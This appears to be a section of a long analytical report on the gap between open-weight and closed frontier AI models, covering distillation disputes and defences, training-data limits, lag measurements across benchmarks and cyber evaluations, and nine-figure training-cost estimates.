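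Later accusations involved many more exchanges. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba for May to July, and more than 12 million to DeepSeek in just 14 days of July. Anthropic counted over a different period for almost every company, so the totals don't reliably show which company took most.

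On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company saw to the first week of July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the campaign can't have contributed much to K3, though it may have helped later models.

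Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called them groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had offered no evidence. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), about the June accusation.

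The ministry is right that the practice isn't confined to China. Elon Musk reportedly admitted in court that xAI distilled OpenAI's models (송, 2026, on the South Korean news site Wikitree). But Anthropic's complaint is about covert collection against its terms, not distillation itself, so this doesn't rebut it.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. It also uses this claim to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, thinks distillation shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong base model to the frontier, but it also credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers, substantial compute and their own strong base models.

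Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance evidently expected distillation to save time, but the ban doesn't show how much.

The number of exchanges measures how much data a company collected, but the data's effect on the finished model could be large or small. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without the data. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a narrower test, in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, so detailed reasoning is more useful to a follower than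 an outline of it, at least for that kind of work.

Distillation probably explains much of how quickly followers acquire new skills such as agentic coding, but it does not explain the low cost of pre-training well, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have documented other sources for much of that saving.

### Defences against distillation

Closed developers spent much of 2026 making their models harder to copy. They now check requests and responses for signs of distillation, look for coordinated activity across accounts, verify some customers more strictly and share warnings with one another. They also protect their models' detailed reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, 54.0 per cent of attempts to extract this reasoning from GPT-6 Astra succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's early results suggest that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data,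 according to EconoTimes. Both companies were testing their own defences, and neither result measures how much worse a follower's next model will be.

Protection against distillation also burdens honest customers. O'Shei objects that people pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Some customers also face tighter terms. 송 reports that OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models from a coding tool owned by SpaceX, but agreed in December to continue only with stronger protections on how the company uses their output.

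Defences against distillation don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can use as teachers. SK Telecom, for example, used its own models and stronger open ones to generate new training data for A.X K2. Better defences could therefore make followers take longer to match the newest closed models while barely changing the cost of matching older ones.

### Skipped experiments

Most research computing goes on experiments and other preparatory work, and a follower that already knows what works might skip much of it. Denain and Wu point out that, if so, final training runs should take a larger share of a follower's research spending than of a leader's. MiniMax spent 23 per cent on final runs and OpenAI 10 per cent, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai spent only 12 per cent. If MiniMax's share was higher only because it skipped experiments, it could develop a model for less than half of OpenAI's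 computing costs, given final runs of equal cost.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Denain and Wu estimate that one of these, Hailuo 02, took about 40 per cent of the company's spending on final runs, but their estimate of its cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12 per cent, the same as Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments behind the video models.

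The share is an imperfect test. A company that gets some answers free might spend the savings on other experiments, which would lower its cost per result but leave the share unchanged. OpenAI's figure is also for 2024, while the other two mostly cover later months. Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies with such wide margins of error.

A follower can skip experiments whose results others have published, but it still has to test new combinations itself. SK Telecom's report describes a small saving of this kind. Its engineers chose 64 attention heads, the units that compare tokens within a layer, partly because of Moonshot's published observations, but they ran their own trials of a newer component on a model with 20 billion parameters.

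### How much text a model needs

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers now use far more text per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used roughly 400, about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

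The table shows this calculation for a model with 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3 has. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation on chips with an H100's peak speed. The last row adds another year of 3.1-fold growth.

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed | Training compute | Final-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3 million |
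| 400 | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $54 million |
| 1,240 | 124 trillion | 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $167 million |

Training on more text can therefore be enough on its own to raise the cost of an open model's final run to nine figures. At these prices, that would take about 74 trillion tokens.

The comparison with Chinchilla is a little misleading because Chinchilla was a dense model and many recent models are mixtures of experts. In data collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, and Kimi K2 on 484 and 15.5. The switch to mixtures of experts can't explain the whole rise, since the dense Qwen2.5-32B was trained on 554 tokens per parameter. Not every new model continues the trend; SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 260 tokens per active parameter.

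Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The three rows of the table would use less than 1 per cent, 13 per cent and 41 per cent of the central estimate. A single developer can assemble much less than the whole stock. SK Telecom gathered 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data, including 9.1 trillion from the English-language web, mostly from a collection that Nvidia had published. The 40 trillion tokens in the table's second row would be two and a half times as much. But SK Telecom trained on only about 8.5 trillion tokens, because it was limited by compute rather than text.

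### Making more data

Developers respond to the shortage partly by getting more out of each token. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) cites the dwindling supply of good human-written data as a reason to do so. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has as many active parameters as its predecessor and was trained on about 15 per cent fewer tokens, yet it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. SK Telecom attributes most of the gain to better data selection, though it also gave the model more experts and changed its architecture.

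Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can add to the supply of training data. A model can rephrase a good passage in several ways, which works better than training on the same passage repeatedly, according to a list of published methods in the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. A model can also write examples of work that people rarely record step by step, such as using several software tools in sequence to finish a task. The quality of the text depends on the model that writes it, so followers benefit each time someone releases a better open model.

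Reinforcement learning requires tasks with checkable results. For example, a training environment might give the model a faulty program and run tests on its repair. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) for such work while training and evaluating Kimi K3. Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of human text but adds computing and engineering costs. It also uses computing less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume considerably lower chip utilisation for this stage than for pre-training.

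### Whether the savings last

The savings on matching an older model should last, because nobody can withdraw a published method or weights that people have already downloaded. Staying close to the newest frontier models is harder. Epoch AI argues that leading companies are more likely to find the next big improvement, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leaders can also run more copies of their best models to speed up their research, and export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

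Open models have still stayed a fairly steady distance behind. Ho tentatively attributes this to a gap in compute that hasn't changed much either, which would mean that imitation has helped followers keep up with the leaders' pace but not close the gap. SemiAnalysis doubts that a single trend describes the gap. It argues that a leading developer jumps ahead with something new, such as reasoning or agents, and the others work out how it was done and catch up until the next jump. An average lag would hide those swings, and a follower's savings would look largest just before the leader pulls away again.

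Moonshot's K3 report argues that open developers have improved post-training quickly while most of their base models have stayed at around a trillion parameters. If that continues, Moonshot expects open models to converge and fall further behind the best closed ones. It therefore built a base model nearly three times as large as K2's, with more than three times as many active parameters. Before any efficiency gains, each training token takes more than three times as much compute.

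## How many months open releases trail closed ones

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model was then 64 days behind the closed frontier, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind, although it had not changed. Both figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka.

### Lag at release and lag today

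Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag at release runs to the day the weights came out, and the lag today runs to the present. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights and 93 days by 3 December.

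Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. By this measure, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

The current lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the average over all days is longer than the typical lag at release. Suppose that each record-setting open model is two months behind when it appears, and that a new one appears every three months. The lag then climbs from two months to five before it drops again, and averages three and a half. Two people could therefore correctly report different lags from the same data, depending on whether they use the lag at release or the average over all days.

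Raschka also gives the lag at release for several earlier models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, so counting from the first date makes its lag up to 11 days shorter.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, with the lag ranging from 5 to 22 months across benchmarks, according to a later Epoch AI article copied on the Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's next two estimates, which used the ECI, were much shorter.

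For the first of these, in October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. The average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which the headline rounds to three. Because ECI scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. By that rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

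Allowing for error when comparing scores can remove a lag. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka makes no allowance for error and puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. OpenAI had released GPT-4o exactly 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B, and on Epoch AI's own index GPT-4o scored 128.4 to Llama's 128.1.

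In May 2026 Epoch AI measured, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, how long it had been since the closed frontier was last level with or behind the best open model available. To allow for error, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the refits. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

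Six months is the better figure if "matching" has its ordinary meaning of scoring at least as high, because a model that loses 19 of 20 comparisons still passes the looser test. The point scores also support it. The open models were eight ECI points behind on average, with an interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress.

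Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the stricter rule. It scored 151.6, which beat GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Its strict lag at release, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release, was therefore 153 days, or five months.

Epoch AI describes the gap in its May study as slightly larger than in October. That is weak evidence of a widening gap, because four months is well inside October's interval and the two calculations differ. The increase from seven points to eight is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which changes the old scores. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October data and less than three points below it in May, so a point did not mean the same thing in both studies.

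### Catching the first model of an era

Developers train towards each generation of benchmarks until scores bunch near the top, and then new benchmarks replace them. SemiAnalysis therefore split the history of language models into three eras and chose a separate set of tests for each. It scored every model relative to the best result of its era and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

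| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

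The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first sold GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

The lag has shrunk less consistently than that. The last halving holds if the agent era starts with Opus 4.5, and SemiAnalysis says most experts do date it from there because the model was so reliable in use. But GPT-5.2 did better on the firm's own tests, and measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell only from 8.5 months to 6. The first figure is doubtful too. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the early tests and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, so an earlier open model may well have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo already. In the same era, DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o (94.1 to 95.5) in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Matching GPT-4o, the era's last closed model, took less than half as long as matching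 GPT-3.5 Turbo, its first.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the choice of tests can change the measured lag. Raschka puts the original R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind the frontier, or a little over four months. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days before R1. On SemiAnalysis's tests, the original R1 was 12.1 points short, and only the updated version in May 2025 closed the gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

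SemiAnalysis also reports that a new closed model appeared every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals shows that a little over two closed models came out in the time open models took to catch up in each of the first two eras, and about three or four in the third. Open models are catching up in fewer months, but the time between closed releases has fallen proportionally more.

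### The length of tasks

Mozilla estimated the lag from data collected by METR, a research organisation that measures how long tasks take human experts and finds the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to the closed models and one to the open ones, and put the lag at about 4.4 months. At any given time, closed models could manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and the two figures fit together:

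lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

In the same fit, the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued. Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction. The difference between the two fitted growth rates is also much less certain than the gap between the two trend lines.

Mozilla's report also puts the best open model five ECI points behind on 1 September 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months, which agrees well with the fit. The date favours open models, though, because it fell only weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

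### Public tests and held-out tests

Leaked questions and training towards the test can inflate a model's score on a public benchmark. Held-out tests make both less likely because the testers keep the questions private.

The clearest comparison is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it did not pick them to suit the result.

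| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
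| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To get a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from exam grading called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting five subject areas equally. On its scale, 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a typical task, although the two were almost level on GPQA Diamond.

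Leaked questions may explain part of the difference between two months and eight, but not all of it, because V4 Pro also did badly on the security puzzles, which are public. DeepSeek's report did not feature those puzzles or either of the held-out tests. Exam-style questions also show little gap between strong models when all of them score above 90 per cent. The difference probably reflects the kind of work tested as much as whether the questions were secret.

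A spring 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found a similar contrast over a longer period. It measured how long open models took to reach each score that a closed model had already reached, with scores mostly spaced five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. In both groups, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

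To keep private test questions away from an open model's developer, testers often run the model through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can lower its score. That is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to check the set-up. Questions can also leak through tests of closed models, because a closed model runs on its developer's servers and the developer receives the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore calls its held-out set only "semi-private".

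CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would have put it at most two months behind. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.6. The lag fell from eight months to six partly because the second evaluation had no abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

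Small details of the test set-up also affect the measured gap. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse more, so the practical gap for them may be smaller in areas such as security.

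### The dispute over Kimi K3

Estimates of the gap varied more for Kimi K3 than for any other single model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the usual view of a six-to-eight-month gap and that the gap was now a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert thought the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*.

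The shortest estimates rely on benchmark scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12. SemiAnalysis found that K3 might even score above Fable 5, released only five weeks before K3, on the firm's own agent tests. Yet its staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly, they think, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

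Both impressions can be right because the gap varies with the kind of work. In figures Mozilla collected, mostly from vendors, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also led a ranking of website coding based on developers' blind votes. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means a grader would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. Another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found 41 per cent of the facts hidden in a very long text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent.

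Lambert, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), suggests a reason for the pattern. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, and followers buy similar ones later at a steep discount. A follower can therefore keep up wherever a benchmark resembles an environment it can buy or build. Lambert expects open models to struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is more private than code and few good tests exist yet. Lambert also believes Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, but considers it naive to attribute their results to that alone.

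If Lambert is right, the lag is longest where nobody has measured it well. Existing measurements can't confirm this, but the result of one unusual test is consistent with it. Epoch AI's furniture assembly benchmark tests visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA pieces, and open-weight models trailed on it by about seven months in September 2026.

### Cybersecurity tests

Governments have tested open models most thoroughly on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute published its first analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

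UK AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. One network has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If the second explanation is right, the longer lag would probably show up in other long tasks.

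UK AISI found an overall gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. It used a 70-task subset of a larger suite so that it could compare new models with old ones, which makes the result some of the best evidence that a gap has narrowed. But the open models matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. The institute warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will reproduce the much larger jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

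Later tests suggest that this jump was hard to match. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was thus well behind the frontier in cyber ability in the same month that commentators were measuring its general lag in weeks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, was six to seven months behind.

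Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete and estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Since 2024 that length has also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could. The measured lag also depends on the token limit used in testing. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, the task length for one closed model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An increase of that size would otherwise take about ten months of progress, so a comparison that gave open and closed models unequal limits could erase the lag or nearly triple it.

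### Whether the gap is shrinking

| Measurement | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis, first model of an era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 or 6 months (agents) |
| UK AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models of April to June 2026) |
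| CAISI, general ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Raschka, lag at release | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

Most of these measurements suggest that the lag is shrinking, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. Raschka's series falls by half between R1 and K3.1 Pro, but hardly changes if it starts six months earlier with Llama 3.1 405B, which trailed by 71 days. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the gap as narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months, but those figures come from other organisations' data, so they aren't a separate finding.

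The comparison across 17 benchmarks, by contrast, found the gap growing, but it started from a low point in January 2025. DeepSeek had just reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method unusually fast, so the gap in almost any later period would look wider by comparison. The comparison also ended in spring 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis's account of jumps followed by catching up fits both results, because a gap that moves in cycles will appear to grow when measured from a low point to an ordinary one, and to shrink when measured from a high point.

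Changes to an index can create a trend by themselves. Artificial Analysis replaces some of the tests in its main Intelligence Index with each new version, so a gap of five points in one version and three in the next may not mean that the gap has really narrowed. Raschka avoided this by using one version of a separate index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for the whole period. However, a fixed set of tests gives developers more time to train towards it.

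Closed developers may also have a better model long before anyone outside can measure it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026 at the earliest, 114 days before the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Counting from that date instead of the release would put Amazon's Ergo more than nine months behind rather than under six. That comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, which must also have finished Ergo some time before publishing it. SemiAnalysis reasonably argues that such delays are nothing new and don't explain why the lag has shortened, since the delay was longer for GPT-4 than for Fable 5. But because of these delays, every figure based on public releases understates how far ahead the leading companies are internally.

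The lag has clearly shortened since 2023, when open models were more than a year behind closed ones. Whether it has shortened since early 2025 is much less certain. On general benchmarks, the best open models of late 2026 are two to three months behind at release. On held-out tests and long tasks, six to eight months is a better estimate, although most of the evidence for it comes from models released before Kimi K3.

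### From a download to a home computer

People who want to run a frontier-level model on their own machine have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. According to the copy of the article on the Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 to 12 months for models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Open models of any size lagged by about 3.5 months on average over a similar period, so matching the frontier on one card took roughly another three to eight months. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer.

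Memory is the main obstacle. The largest models in that study had 40 billion parameters, which take up 20 gigabytes at four bits each and fit in the card's 32. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision. That would fill 44 such cards or 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 data-centre chips. At eight bits per parameter, it would fill 35 H100s. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Newer chips hold more, so fewer would be needed, but the equipment is still far beyond a household budget.

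The largest open models have also been growing. DeepSeek's biggest has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and Kimi K3 has three-quarters more. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best open models for different kinds of hardware. The leading open model scored three points below the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's index. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leading open model, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below it. For someone with a single GPU, limited hardware therefore lowers performance far more than choosing an open model over a closed one.

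Most users don't need to own the hardware. Hosting companies run large open models and charge by the token. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. Customers of these companies can use a model soon after its developer publishes the weights. The extra months matter to people who need to run a model on their own computer, for instance because they can't share their data or have no reliable internet connection.

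## Which open releases have cost nine figures

Whether any openly released model has cost $100 million depends on what the cost includes. The simplest rule is to include only the final training run. A release then qualifies if the developer published the weights and renting the chips for that run would have cost between $100 million and $999 million.

By that rule, no open release had clearly cost nine figures by December 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and would have cost more than $100 million only at prices above $3.24 per GPU-hour. Kimi K3 may have cost more than Llama, but Moonshot has not published how much text it trained the model on. If the rule also counts experiments and failed runs, Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly cost more than $100 million, and Kimi K3 probably did too.

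### How much training $100 million buys

At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, the figures used earlier, $100 million rents 50 million GPU-hours, enough for about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu used, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations (at 15 per cent utilisation and $3.00 per GPU-hour) and 8.3 × 10²⁵ (at 35 per cent and $1.50).

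Both extremes are unlikely, because Denain and Wu treated the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If price and utilisation vary independently, there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between about 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵. The median is 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little below the 4.5 × 10²⁵ given by the rounder inputs of 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, because the medians of their distributions are about 23 per cent and $2.12. The rounder inputs therefore slightly understate the cost of training.

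A quick test of whether pre-training cost more than $100 million is whether a model's active parameters, in billions, multiplied by its training tokens, in trillions, exceed about 7,400. This threshold comes from dividing 4.5 × 10²⁵ by the six in the rule of thumb for training compute. (At the two extremes, the threshold is 3,000 or 13,900.) For DeepSeek-V3, the product is only 548 (37 × 14.8).

The test covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for it in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent utilisation, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, two-fifths as many as in pre-training.

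### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying its parameters in billions by its training tokens in trillions gives 6,318, not far below the threshold. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $85 million at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

Because Meta published its GPU-hours, we can estimate the cost without assuming a utilisation rate, and the only unknown is the price per GPU-hour. The 30.84 million hours imply that the chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak, the top of Denain and Wu's range, so the run cost less than the formula suggests.

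| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 30.84 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $46 million |
| $2.00 | $62 million |
| $3.00 | $93 million |
| $3.24 | $100 million |
| $3.50 | $108 million |
| $5.51 | $170 million |

The last row corresponds to the best-known outside estimate. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, an annual survey of the field, put the model's training cost at about $170 million, using cloud rental prices. If the Index counted the same hours, it assumed a price of about $5.50 per hour.

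A price that high has some justification, because H100s were scarce when Meta trained the model, and a short rental from a large cloud company cost far more per GPU-hour than a long contract for thousands of chips. Denain and Wu chose their range of $1.50 to $3.00 for models released mostly in 2025, after prices had fallen. But a company that needs 30 million GPU-hours doesn't pay the list price, and Meta owned its chips, so it paid no rent. Halving the Index's figure, to allow for the usual difference between rental and amortised estimates, gives $85 million.

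Whether Llama 3.1 405B counts as a nine-figure model depends on how its final run is costed. One prominent estimate puts the cost at nine figures, but most other methods put it at eight.

Comparing Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4 avoids some of this trouble, because both models' costs can be estimated the same way. The AI Index estimated that GPT-4 cost about $79 million to train and that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly, cost twice as much. Llama also took nearly twice as many operations to train, 3.8 × 10²⁵ compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If GPT-4 counts as a nine-figure model because Altman said it cost "more than" $100 million, it's hard to justify excluding Llama 3.1 405B.

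Meta also trained two smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training all three took 39.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $79 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The total would reach $100 million at $2.54 per GPU-hour, a lower price than for the largest model alone.

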